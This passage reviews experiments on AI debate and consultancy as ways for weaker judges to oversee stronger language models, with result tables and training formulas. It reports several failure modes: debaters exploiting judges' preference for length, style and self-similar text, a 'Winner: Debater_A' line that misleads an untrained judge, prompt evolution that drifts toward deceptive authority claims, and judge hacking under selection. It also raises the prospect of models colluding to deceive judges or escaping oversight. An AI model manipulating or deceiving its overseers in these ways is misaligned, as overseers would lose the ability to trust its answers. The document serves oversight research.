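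Accuracy may therefore have risen with persuasiveness partly because the judge valued quotations, which usually favour the truth. The evidence for this is only correlational, since Khan and colleagues did not vary the number of quotations while holding everything else fixed.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way of knowing. They expect useful forms of debate to need evidence the judge can trust, such as experimental data in physics.

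According to Carro and colleagues, Zachary Kenton and others raised a related objection in 2024, that an experiment can test only part of the theory behind debate if the debaters' main advantage is information.

### Stronger judges

All three judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debater skill. It also distinguished stronger debaters from weaker ones more sharply. When GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-8 debated GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-32, the weaker debater won 18% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, compared with 25% when Claude 2.1 judged the same transcripts and 30% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

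As the judge's underlying model improved, debate closed more of the accuracy gap between a judge with no help and one that could read the story, while consultancy closed less of it.

Khan and colleagues improved judges without switching to different models. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few example debates with the correct verdicts raised its accuracy by up to 6 points. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people made it as accurate as Claude 2.1, but only when the training data contained the correct answers alone. It got worse when they also trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

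### Extra rounds and longer speeches

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges were most accurate after one or two. After the second round, GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. If rebuttal exposes errors, as the original theory of debate holds, more rounds should have helped.

Neither debater can answer the other in the first round. If the judge does about as well after one round as it ever will, the benefit of debate in this setting comes mostly from seeing evidence for both answers. The experiment gives little support to the idea that rebuttal exposes lies. Khan and colleagues used three rounds in their main experiments because they thought this was the minimum for a real exchange.

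They suggest that the incorrect debater may become more persuasive as a debate goes on. In their own selection scores, however, GPT-4-Turbo rated the incorrect debater's speeches as less convincing in later rounds. Both findings can be true because GPT-4-Turbo scored each new speech against the stock reply, while the final verdict depended on what the opponent actually wrote.

Extra rounds did help in consultancy, where another copy of GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant between speeches. Incorrect consultants became less persuasive as the questioning continued. Khan and colleagues think asking more questions may have made the judge less inclined to agree.

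Length was a more serious problem for measuring persuasiveness. In a tournament between debaters instructed to write 100, 200 or 300 words, those who wrote more earned higher ratings. The judge preferred longer speeches even when their arguments were worse. Critique-and-refinement had looked successful in early tests partly because it often made speeches much longer. The researchers could not tell whether the revised speeches were any better.

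The researchers responded by asking for 100 words and, when they had enough alternatives, rejecting speeches shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Without such a limit, best-of-N could have produced debaters that earned high ratings only by writing at length. The rise in accuracy with persuasiveness therefore depends on the researchers having noticed and blocked this bias toward length. Any debater selected to win could still exploit a bias they did not notice.

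### Models that are reluctant to lie

Debaters assigned a wrong answer sometimes conceded, even when explicitly told not to. This makes debate look better than it is. If a model conceded every time it was wrong, the judge would be right every time, but the result would not show how accurate the judge would be with a model that was willing to lie.

Khan and colleagues tried to reduce these concessions. They gave both sides the same instructions and tuned the prompts to raise Elo ratings rather than judge accuracy, because conceding lowers a debater's rating but raises accuracy. They also used the most plausible wrong answer to each question, which gave the false side more to argue. Small changes in wording still mattered, and one revision of the consultant's prompt caused concessions on an extra 3% of the questions.

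The models probably still tended to avoid lying to some extent. This tendency could explain part of the true side's advantage. It could also explain part of the growth in that advantage if it was stronger in the more capable models. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

### Evolving prompts for persuasion or for truth

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* later used the same dataset to test whether persuasion is a better target than truth. The team, from the University of Groningen and the French computer science institute Inria, improved the debaters' instructions without changing the models, which were versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The debaters and judge came from the same model family, and only the debaters could read the story.

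The team began with 35 short prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One prompt told the debater to use statistics, and another simply told it to lie. In each of 20 generations, the team tested the prompts against each other in debates, dropped the weaker half, and had a model write new versions of the rest. For the family of deliberately inept strategies, the team kept the worst prompts instead.

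Both versions used the same debate rules. In the persuasion version, the team selected prompts by whether they won debates, without using the correct answers. In the truth version, the team selected prompts in pairs, keeping a pair if its debate led the judge to the correct answer.

The team measured how well strategies generalise to questions outside their training set. For the 15 highest-rated strategies from each version, they subtracted judge accuracy on new questions from accuracy on the training questions. A positive gap means a strategy did worse on the new questions. The gaps, in percentage points, were as follows.

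| Model and target | 3 training questions | 5 training questions | 10 training questions | 100 training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, persuasion | −2.27 | −2.77 | −1.08 | −0.37 |
| 7B, truth | 11.67 | 4.67 | 4.75 | 0.22 |
| 32B, persuasion | 1.52 | −1.92 | 0.04 | −0.29 |
| 32B, truth | 3.33 | 0.00 | 2.45 | −1.90 |
| 72B, persuasion | −7.11 | −2.27 | −0.71 | −0.41 |
| 72B, truth | 2.59 | −6.00 | 2.33 | 2.77 |

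Strategies evolved for persuasion had a smaller gap than those evolved for truth in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The largest difference, 13.94 points, came from the smallest model with three training questions. With 100 questions, the differences were much smaller, and the truth strategies had the smaller gap for the 32B model. The persuasion strategies often matched or beat the truth strategies on new questions, although the truth strategies often did better on the training questions.

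A lower gap is not always better, however. A gap of −7.11 means that strategies did better on the new questions than on the ones used to develop them, probably because the new questions were easier. This can easily happen with only three questions of each kind. The confidence intervals come from resampling the 15 strategies, so they do not show how much the results would change with different questions.

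The result is therefore mainly evidence that choosing strategies by the answer key can overfit when there are very few questions. It does not show that judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. The team examined that relationship separately, for the 7B model with 10 questions, and found a correlation of 0.892 between a strategy's Elo rating and judge accuracy on new questions. But the correlation covered all seven families, including the inept one, so it may partly reflect judges doing badly when both debaters argue incompetently.

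The team also did not mention verified quotations in its instructions to debaters and judges. If the correlation holds on more questions, it would suggest that accuracy can rise with persuasiveness even when the judge cannot check what debaters say about the story.

In an example run with the 7B model and 100 questions, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. By then, the deceptive prompts had become long instructions to pose as the leading authority on the subject and claim that experts overwhelmingly agreed. The team warns that optimising for persuasion alone can encourage deception, and proposes combining it with rewards for correct answers where available.

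## The same test when the judge sees the whole problem

Khan and colleagues measured the rise in judge accuracy in debates where the judge could not read the story. The more persuasive debaters quoted more of the story, which could explain much of the gain. When the judge sees the whole problem, debaters have no hidden source to quote, so any gain has to come from their arguments.

### Nine tasks and four judges

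Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both settings in one experiment. They turned nine datasets into questions with two possible answers and drew 128 questions from each.

| Task | Questions | What the judge cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reading comprehension on long stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
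| GPQA, extractive version | Graduate-level science | An expert's explanation of the right answer |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college exams | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods | Nothing |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic, with two short programs as the answers | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | Nothing |
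| MMMU | College questions with images | Nothing |

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultants. Each debate had three rounds. For each speech, the debater wrote four versions and submitted the one it rated most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both settings. On the hidden-text tasks, debate also beat the harder baseline of a judge answering alone, for every judge except Gemma 7B. But no judge was as accurate with a debate as when it read the article.

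On text tasks where the judge could see the whole problem, the effect of debate depended on the judge. Gemma 7B was more accurate alone, while GPT-3.5 was more accurate with a debate (p = 0.037). The difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not statistically significant. Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone. On the questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference.

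Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results for the two mid-strength judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which gained a little or nothing from debate. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. They suspect that the results understate what debate could do, because developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge arguments.

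### Stronger debaters and flat accuracy

To test the effect of persuasiveness, the same team compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. Each wrote a single opening speech, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings between different debaters. The team computed Elo ratings with a scale factor of 500 instead of the usual 400, so a debater rated 100 points higher is expected to win 61% of the time rather than 64%.

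Every debater had a higher rating when it defended the true answer. On the hidden-text tasks, this advantage grew slightly with the debater's overall rating, and judge accuracy rose too, though less than in Khan's experiments. On the visible tasks, the advantage showed no clear trend, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and judge accuracy hardly changed from one debater to the next.

Best-of-4 raised the rating of Gemini Pro 1.5 but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues consider the lack of improvement a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since best-of-N is a stand-in for training that takes less compute.

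A serious weakness of the test was that its main judge was at least as capable as every debater, so the visible tasks did not measure whether the speeches help a judge who is less capable than the debaters. The team repeated the analysis with the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge and got broadly similar results. But the debaters still gave only opening speeches, so they could not expose each other's errors.

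Other researchers also found that more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate on GSM8K. They used 100 problems, each with the right answer and a wrong answer supported by a false proof. Seven models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took part in single-round debates, and four models judged. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge working alone.

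Their results also cast some doubt on the ratings. As a judge, GPT-3.5 sided most often with the GPT-3.5 debater, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with the larger Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last among the debaters, while neither Llama judge did. An Elo rating may therefore partly measure how closely a debater resembles its judge, which is unrelated to the truth. Differences in the evidence may outweigh this preference when the judge depends on quotations, but little else may distinguish the debaters on a school arithmetic problem.

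The trend was also flat because judges sometimes could not use good arguments. Kenton and colleagues read 24 visible-task debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Twelve were PrOntoQA puzzles, in which a list of facts and rules determines whether, for example, a cat called Fae is herbivorous. The judge's own faulty logic caused 11 of these 12 mistakes, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. The other 12 were TruthfulQA questions. The dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous question in six of them, and obviously poor debating by the honest side caused only two of the mistakes.

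For the story debates, by contrast, Khan and colleagues attributed most wrong verdicts to the correct debater's poor choice of evidence. Training can improve that choice, but it helps less when the debater has already given a correct refutation that the judge failed to follow.

### Letting the consultant choose its answer

Debate's advantage over consultancy on these tasks may be weak evidence for debate, because an assigned consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Roger (2024) had already proposed a stronger baseline in *Open consultancy*, where the consultant chooses its own answer, is trained to be as convincing as possible, and has its choice accepted. If the truth is easier to argue for, even a model trying to deceive its overseers has to argue for the truth to earn its reward.

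This can work even when the judge is erratic. Suppose the case for the right answer is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any one speech is mostly random. A judge who compares two speeches in a debate will then pick the right answer only slightly more than half the time. A consultant that cannot predict the randomness does best by always choosing the right answer, so under these assumptions its choice is far more reliable than any single verdict by the judge.

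A researcher who had run experiments with assigned consultants replied to Roger that the 50/50 split was meant to make it easier to measure how much information each format adds. If a model is known to be right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising it. The researcher also pointed out that a debater trained to win should choose its own answer too, so the fair comparison for open consultancy is a debate in which the debaters choose their answers.

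A second reply challenged the assumption that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood even without an opponent. A model can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who sees only one may accept it. In a debate, the judge can compare the two. Roger agreed that interaction between arguments often matters and that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate for very capable models, but said only experiments can show when, and on which tasks, this interaction starts to matter.

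Kenton and colleagues estimated the effect of this freedom from existing transcripts. They kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer was the one Gemini Pro 1.5 would have chosen. In the debates, they likewise treated the debater with that answer as the protagonist. The model's choice was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the visible-text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

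Roger noticed that in the first published results, judges weaker than the consultant would have been more accurate on the visible tasks if they had just trusted it. The team checked its code and found a bug that selected transcripts by the weak judge's answer instead of the consultant's. With the bug fixed, weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as the consultant, and more accurate than in open debate. The team published revised plots on 11 July 2024 in a forum post also called *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

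That correction weakens the case for using debate to get right answers, but not for using it to catch wrong ones. In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, the judge did somewhat worse than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, and much better when the protagonist was wrong.

### Selecting solutions against a judge and a critic

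In July 2026, a team at Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to test whether optimizing for the verdict leads a model to better answers, which matters if the verdict is to serve as a reward. The proposer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a much weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions came from competitive programming, the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and formal proofs in the language Lean. The team chose questions that Sonnet solved more than 5% but at most 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

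Khan and colleagues had selected speeches against a stock reply. The Arcadia team instead compared each solution with many real critiques, in a procedure they call nested best-of-N:

1. Sonnet writes 50 solutions to a question, then 50 critiques of each solution. Its instructions forbid the critic to concede.
2. The judge reads a solution with one of its critiques and answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. The probability it gives to "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" together, is the proposer's chance of winning.
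3. For each solution, best-of-m picks the critique that leaves the proposer the lowest chance. The average chance under this selection is the solution's value.
4. Best-of-n then picks the solution with the highest value.
5. Proposer accuracy is the probability that the solution picked in this way is correct.

The team did not need to draw new samples for every n. If the 50 solutions are ranked from the worst value (1) to the best (50), best-of-n picks the one ranked r with probability

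(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen. The top solution's chance rises to 18% with n = 10 and 33% with n = 20. The same method works for critiques, so the team could increase the optimisation pressure on the proposer and the critic separately. Adding 20 rebuttals to each critique brought the total to about 52,500 model calls, or roughly $500, per question.

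Without a critic, selecting programs that the judge rated highly raised its approval but lowered the share of programs that were correct. This is judge hacking, and it appeared with no more than 20 samples to choose from. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points.

Adding a critic reduced the damage on the programs and the Lean proofs. The judge approved fewer solutions, and more of those selected were correct. But choosing the strongest of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no detectable difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks.

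Letting the proposer answer the critique raised accuracy further on the programs and puzzles. On the Lean proofs, it raised the proposer's win rate but lowered accuracy, so the rebuttals apparently helped wrong proofs pass. The team also tried replacing the debate with a longer thinking budget for Sonnet, which was less useful than debate for programs and puzzles but more useful for proofs.

Training a critic may still help despite the null result, because the samples were too few to detect a small benefit or harm. The comparison was also demanding because the unselected critic already benefited from averaging, with each solution's value reflecting the judge's reaction to all 50 of its critiques. In a follow-up analysis, averaging over several ordinary critiques had a large effect, while picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

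One pair of critiques shows what selecting a critic can reward. Sonnet had guessed a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two points attached, the formula gives 6. The weaker critique's calculation for this case also gave 6, and the judge ended at 59% in favour of the solution. The stronger critique's calculation gave 4, which it presented as proof that the formula was wrong, and the judge ended at zero. Arcadia Alignment count this as a successful counterexample.

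The right answer is 5. The first move reaches one of the two points. Each later trip through the centre takes two moves and has an even chance of ending at the other point, so the walker needs two such trips on average. Both the formula and the calculation used to refute it were wrong. If a critic makes 50 error-prone attempts at a calculation, some will probably contradict even a correct formula, and a judge who cannot check the arithmetic may believe them.

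On another programming problem, even the strongest critique contained no working counterexample, and selecting the critic lowered accuracy. Sonnet also had its reasoning mode turned off. Its critiques often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, which probably made the judge doubt the real one.

Best-of-N picks winners separately for each question, so only training could reveal judge hacking in which a model learns a trick on some questions and then uses it on all of them.

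### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for why critics help some judges and not others. They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems or 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzle set above. In each pair, the stronger model played both proposer and critic, and the weaker one judged. The critic could agree with the proposer, and the baseline was open consultancy.

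They scored the judge by macro-F1. For correct solutions, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, FP the number of incorrect ones it approves, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. A second F1 score treats rejecting an incorrect solution as the success, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves them all. Its accuracy is 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

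Debate improved on consultancy for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge itself worked through the problem.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
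| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the team gave the judge a simpler prompt, mainly because the judge then did better in consultancy. In the three successful pairs, the improvement came largely from rejecting wrong solutions. The judge approved 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of them, while it rejected correct solutions at roughly the same rate.

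Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees the solution without the critic's speech, and the judge must treat that speech as a set of claims to check. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic was not meaningfully better than the judge. Those judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the speech. It was not enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since that was true of all five pairs.

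The experiment cannot separate the effects of the two conditions, because it had only five pairs and the conditions always held or failed together. Later figures from the same team also raise doubts about how much the successful judges checked. For the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because the critic made its mistakes on harder problems, but the team suspects that much of the benefit came from judges simply following a critic that was usually right.

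That would be a weakness if training rewarded the critic for winning. Elasky and colleagues compared different models but never selected or trained any of them to persuade, and their critic did not have to oppose correct solutions. They identified judges that a capable critic can help, but did not test what would happen to those judges as the critic learned to win.

A researcher familiar with earlier debate experiments responded to the work by arguing that a critic who may agree is more like an assistant to the grader than an opponent. He also questioned the use of macro-F1, because it favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly balanced. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the judge guesses at random. Its macro-F1 is 0.50 if it approves half the solutions, but only about 0.40 if it approves 90%, although its accuracy is 50% either way. Consultancy makes judges approve more solutions,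 so debate might score better even if neither format helped the judge tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The team found that this explains little of the gain. For the stronger Qwen pair, judges guessing at random with the same approval rates would differ in accuracy by about 1 point. The team also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions. Random guessing scores 50% on this measure however often the judge approves. The three successful pairs gained 13.1 to 14.3 points in balanced accuracy, and the other two still showed no significant change.

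The choice of baseline matters more. In June 2026 the team added competition mathematics, where the judge's macro-F1 for the gpt-oss pair was 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. The same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution. For that pair, debate only cancelled the harm from hearing the proposer defend itself.

Rebuttals made little difference in the three successful pairs, where the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues had found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. Rebuttals may matter more when the judge can do less alone. In mathematics experiments in 2026, Kenton and colleagues found extra turns more useful when they stopped the judge from reasoning step by step. The judge in the Arcadia experiments also answered without reasoning, but letting it reason about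 the programs changed the results very little.

### A wider gap between judge and debaters

The gap in ability between judge and debaters varied widely in these experiments. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged copies of itself. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5% of the puzzles alone, and the debater it judged could solve 62.5%. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap grows. They measured general ability by a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They also gave each model separate ratings for its skill as a judge and as a debater trying to defeat the judge.

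On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating a given judge. The pattern was similar on PrOntoQA and on QuALITY's hidden stories, while on BoolQ the capability of either judge or debater made little difference. Engels and colleagues expected debater capability not to matter because the debaters oppose each other, and better models help both the true side and the false side. This result is better than a decline in accuracy, but Khan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with hidden text.

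The team also considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The chain works only if every step works, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of five steps worked 90% of the time, the whole chain would work 59% of the time.

Engels and colleagues estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time with a total gap of 400 Elo points in general ability. At that gap, the Elo formula predicts that voters prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time. The success rates were far lower for the other three forms of oversight they studied, including 10.0% for finding hidden backdoors in code and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated war game. All the rates fell when the system at the end of the chain was stronger.

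These figures come from curves fitted to existing models, since nobody ran such a chain. They also assume that the two debaters oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

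## Training debaters by self-play on reading comprehension

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive mainly by choosing among their speeches. Two other teams trained the debaters themselves, also using the QuALITY story questions and a judge who could not read the story. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, saw no clear link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. A year later, Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

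### Rewarding Claude 2 for the judge's verdict

Radhakrishnan worked at the AI company Anthropic and used versions of its model Claude 2 as both debaters and judge. In earlier attempts at the company, models had failed to engage with their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds. In Radhakrishnan's setup, each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, so it could only guess at the other side's case and answer it in advance. Radhakrishnan trained on 1,586 questions and held back 500 for testing.

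The judge model gave each answer a logit, a raw score that it converts into a probability. An argument's reward was the logit of its own answer minus the logit of the other answer. For example, if the judge gave answer A a logit of 2.0 and answer B a logit of 0.5, it was about 82% confident in A. The argument for A then received a reward of 1.5, and the argument for B received −1.5. Reinforcement learning made the debater more likely to produce arguments with high rewards.

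Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers. In early runs without this step, the debaters learned to exploit the judge's stylistic preferences. When they defended a wrong answer, they conceded that the right one might look correct at first glance, then claimed that a closer look favoured their own. Radhakrishnan reports that this stopped being a problem once the judge was trained too.

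Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on the test questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, estimated that the debaters improved by about 100 Elo points, and concluded that the whole system got better at finding the truth even as dishonest debaters became more effective.

However, these accuracy figures compare versions of the judge, each averaged over the same set of weaker and stronger debaters. They show that a judge improves when it is trained on the correct answers. To see the effect of persuasion, Radhakrishnan plotted each judge's accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings and found no strong trend.

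Radhakrishnan thought the most likely reason was the limited ability of current models, and did not consider the result strong evidence against debate. The experiment's design may also have hidden an effect. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers was right about 67% of the time, so the arguments had less room to improve accuracy than in Khan's experiments, where such a judge did no better than guessing. The debaters also quoted about as much of the story at the end of training as at the beginning. If a judge that cannot read the story benefits mainly from quotations, debaters that learn to win without quoting more may not make it more accurate.

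### A calibrated judge

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge before they trained any debaters to win, then left it unchanged. This is closer to how a developer would have to use debate, because a developer with an answer key would not need a judge. Radhakrishnan had proposed a similar test as a next step, in which researchers would train a judge on questions with known answers, freeze it, and continue training the debaters on a new task.

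The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo. Without extra training, it agreed too readily with consultants, and its confidence was usually close to 0% or 100%. Such extreme confidence makes a poor reward, because if the judge is 99% confident after either of two speeches, the debater gets almost no information about which was better.

Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge model on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from earlier experiments. They trained it to predict the human judges' decisions and confidence, even though roughly one in ten of those decisions may have been wrong. They wanted the judge to be calibrated, so that when it was 70% confident, it would be right about 70% of the time. The percentages the judge wrote were less reliable than the probability it assigned to each debater's name when announcing the winner, so they used that probability instead.

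*NYU Debate Training Update* (July 2024) describes an earlier version of this judge. The team measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a judge that always answers 50% scores 0.25. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.29, worse than that baseline, and the fine-tuned judge scored 0.17. Fine-tuning also protected the judge from simple tricks. For example, ending a speech with "Winner: Debater_A" raised the original judge's error rate by 10 percentage points but had no effect on the fine-tuned one.

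### From judge confidence to a training preference

The debaters were copies of Llama3-8B, a small open model that another company had adapted to read texts as long as these stories. Open models debate poorly without preparation. The ones the team tried first were long-winded and sounded like school debaters, even opening with "Good morning, judge". Arnesen and colleagues therefore first trained Llama to imitate 2,574 speeches, most from Khan's strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, and the rest from debates between people. They then trained the resulting model to win debates.

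To generate training data, the team used a method they call branching rollouts. In each self-play debate, they chose one side at random as the target. Suppose the target defends answer A:

1. The target writes two alternative opening speeches, and its opponent writes one. Each of the target's openings begins a separate branch of the debate.
2. In each branch, the target writes two alternative replies and the opponent writes one, which produces four complete debates.
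3. The judge reads all four. Suppose its confidence in A is 80% and 70% in the two debates that began with the first opening, and 60% and 50% in the two that began with the second.
4. An opening's score is the average over its two debates, which gives 75% for the first and 55% for the second. A reply appears in only one debate, so its score is the judge's confidence in that debate.

The four debates therefore provide three comparisons, one between the two openings and one between each pair of replies.

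Arnesen and colleagues then used a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method that takes pairs of outputs and makes the model favour the better one. Standard DPO records only which output was better, so it would treat scores of 75% and 55% in the same way as scores of 99% and 1%. The modified version turns the gap between the scores into a target probability:

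P = σ(γ(r₀ − r₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₀ and r₁ are the scores of the two speeches. The function σ turns any number into a probability and maps zero to 50%. The constant γ sets how strongly the target depends on the gap between the scores, and the team used γ = 7 for debaters. The gap of 0.20 between the openings gives σ(1.4), or 80%. The gap of 0.10 between each pair of replies gives σ(0.7), or 67%.

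The method compares this target with the preference that the model has acquired in training:

P_θ = σ(β[log(π_θ(y₀) / π_ref(y₀)) − log(π_θ(y₁) / π_ref(y₁))])

In this formula, y₀ and y₁ are the two speeches, π_θ(y) is the probability that the model in training would write speech y at that point in the debate, and π_ref(y) is the same probability for the starting version. Before training the two versions are identical, so P_θ is 50% for every pair. The smaller the constant β, which the team set at 0.5, the further the model's probabilities must move from the starting version's for P_θ to reach a given value.

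Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ) − α π_θ(y_w)

The first two terms together are the cross-entropy, which is lowest when P_θ equals P. In the example, the model reaches the 80% target once the first opening is about 16 times as likely, relative to the second, as it was in the starting version. Standard DPO sets the target at 100%, which no finite change can reach, so it would keep raising the first opening's likelihood relative to the second.

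The last term, weighted by α = 0.005, slightly rewards the model for making the higher-scoring speech, y_w, more likely. Without it, training could lower the probability of both speeches, as long as the lower-scoring one's fell more. Arnesen and colleagues print this term with a plus sign, but it needs a minus sign to serve the purpose they give, because training reduces the loss.

The team also tried rewarding the logarithm of the judge's confidence, which treats a rise from 5% to 10% like a rise from 50% to 100%. A model trained this way beat one trained with standard DPO in 67% of debates, but won only 41% against one trained on the plain confidence score. The team trained the final models in two rounds, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches from 1,252 questions. The debaters' rewards never depended on the correct answers.

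### How much accuracy improved

Arnesen and colleagues tested copies of the debater saved at different stages of training on 433 new questions. The fully trained debater beat the starting version 82.5% of the time. When each version debated a copy of itself, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debater than with the starting version (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge had never trained on speeches from these debaters.

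Accuracy improved much less than persuasiveness. By the Elo formula, a win rate of 82.5% corresponds to a lead of about 270 points. If accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, for example, the advantage of defending the true answer would have grown by only about 40 points. So most of what the debaters learned must have helped them about equally whether they defended the true answer or a false one. The comparison is approximate because the team decided each win by averaging the judge's confidence over two debates with the sides swapped.

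Judge accuracy rose with debater skill on both easy and hard questions (p < 10⁻⁴ for each). The team asked the starting version of the debater which answer it would rather defend, and counted a question as easy if it chose the correct one and hard if it didn't. It chose correctly 66% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues say that if accuracy had risen only on the easy questions, they would have had to take more seriously the possibility that debate works only on simple questions.

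Even on the hard questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time after a debate. But the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, is far more capable than the Llama3-8B debaters and lacked only the story. It could often identify which quotation answered the question even when the debaters could not. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about debaters that reason better than their judge. Arnesen and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger debaters might learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments.

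### Hearing both sides without a debate

In a debate, unlike in ordinary consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer and can compare the two directly, and the speeches come from models that trained against an opponent and could reply to one. Arnesen and colleagues separated these differences by adding two new forms of consultancy to the ordinary form, which they call single consultancy.

In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the experimenters average the judge's confidence across the two. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in A after hearing the consultant for A, and 70% confident in B (so 30% in A) after hearing the consultant for B. In single consultancy, the judge would accept both answers and be right once and wrong once. In ensembled consultancy, its average confidence in A is (80% + 30%) / 2 = 55%, so it chooses A. Averaging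 cancels any general tendency to agree with whoever is speaking.

In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees the other's. All three forms used the same consultant, which the team had trained to win at single consultancy. The table gives judge accuracy averaged over all checkpoints.

| Format | What the judge reads | All questions | Easy | Hard |
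|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer, assessed separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers, side by side | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers by debaters who can reply to each other | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

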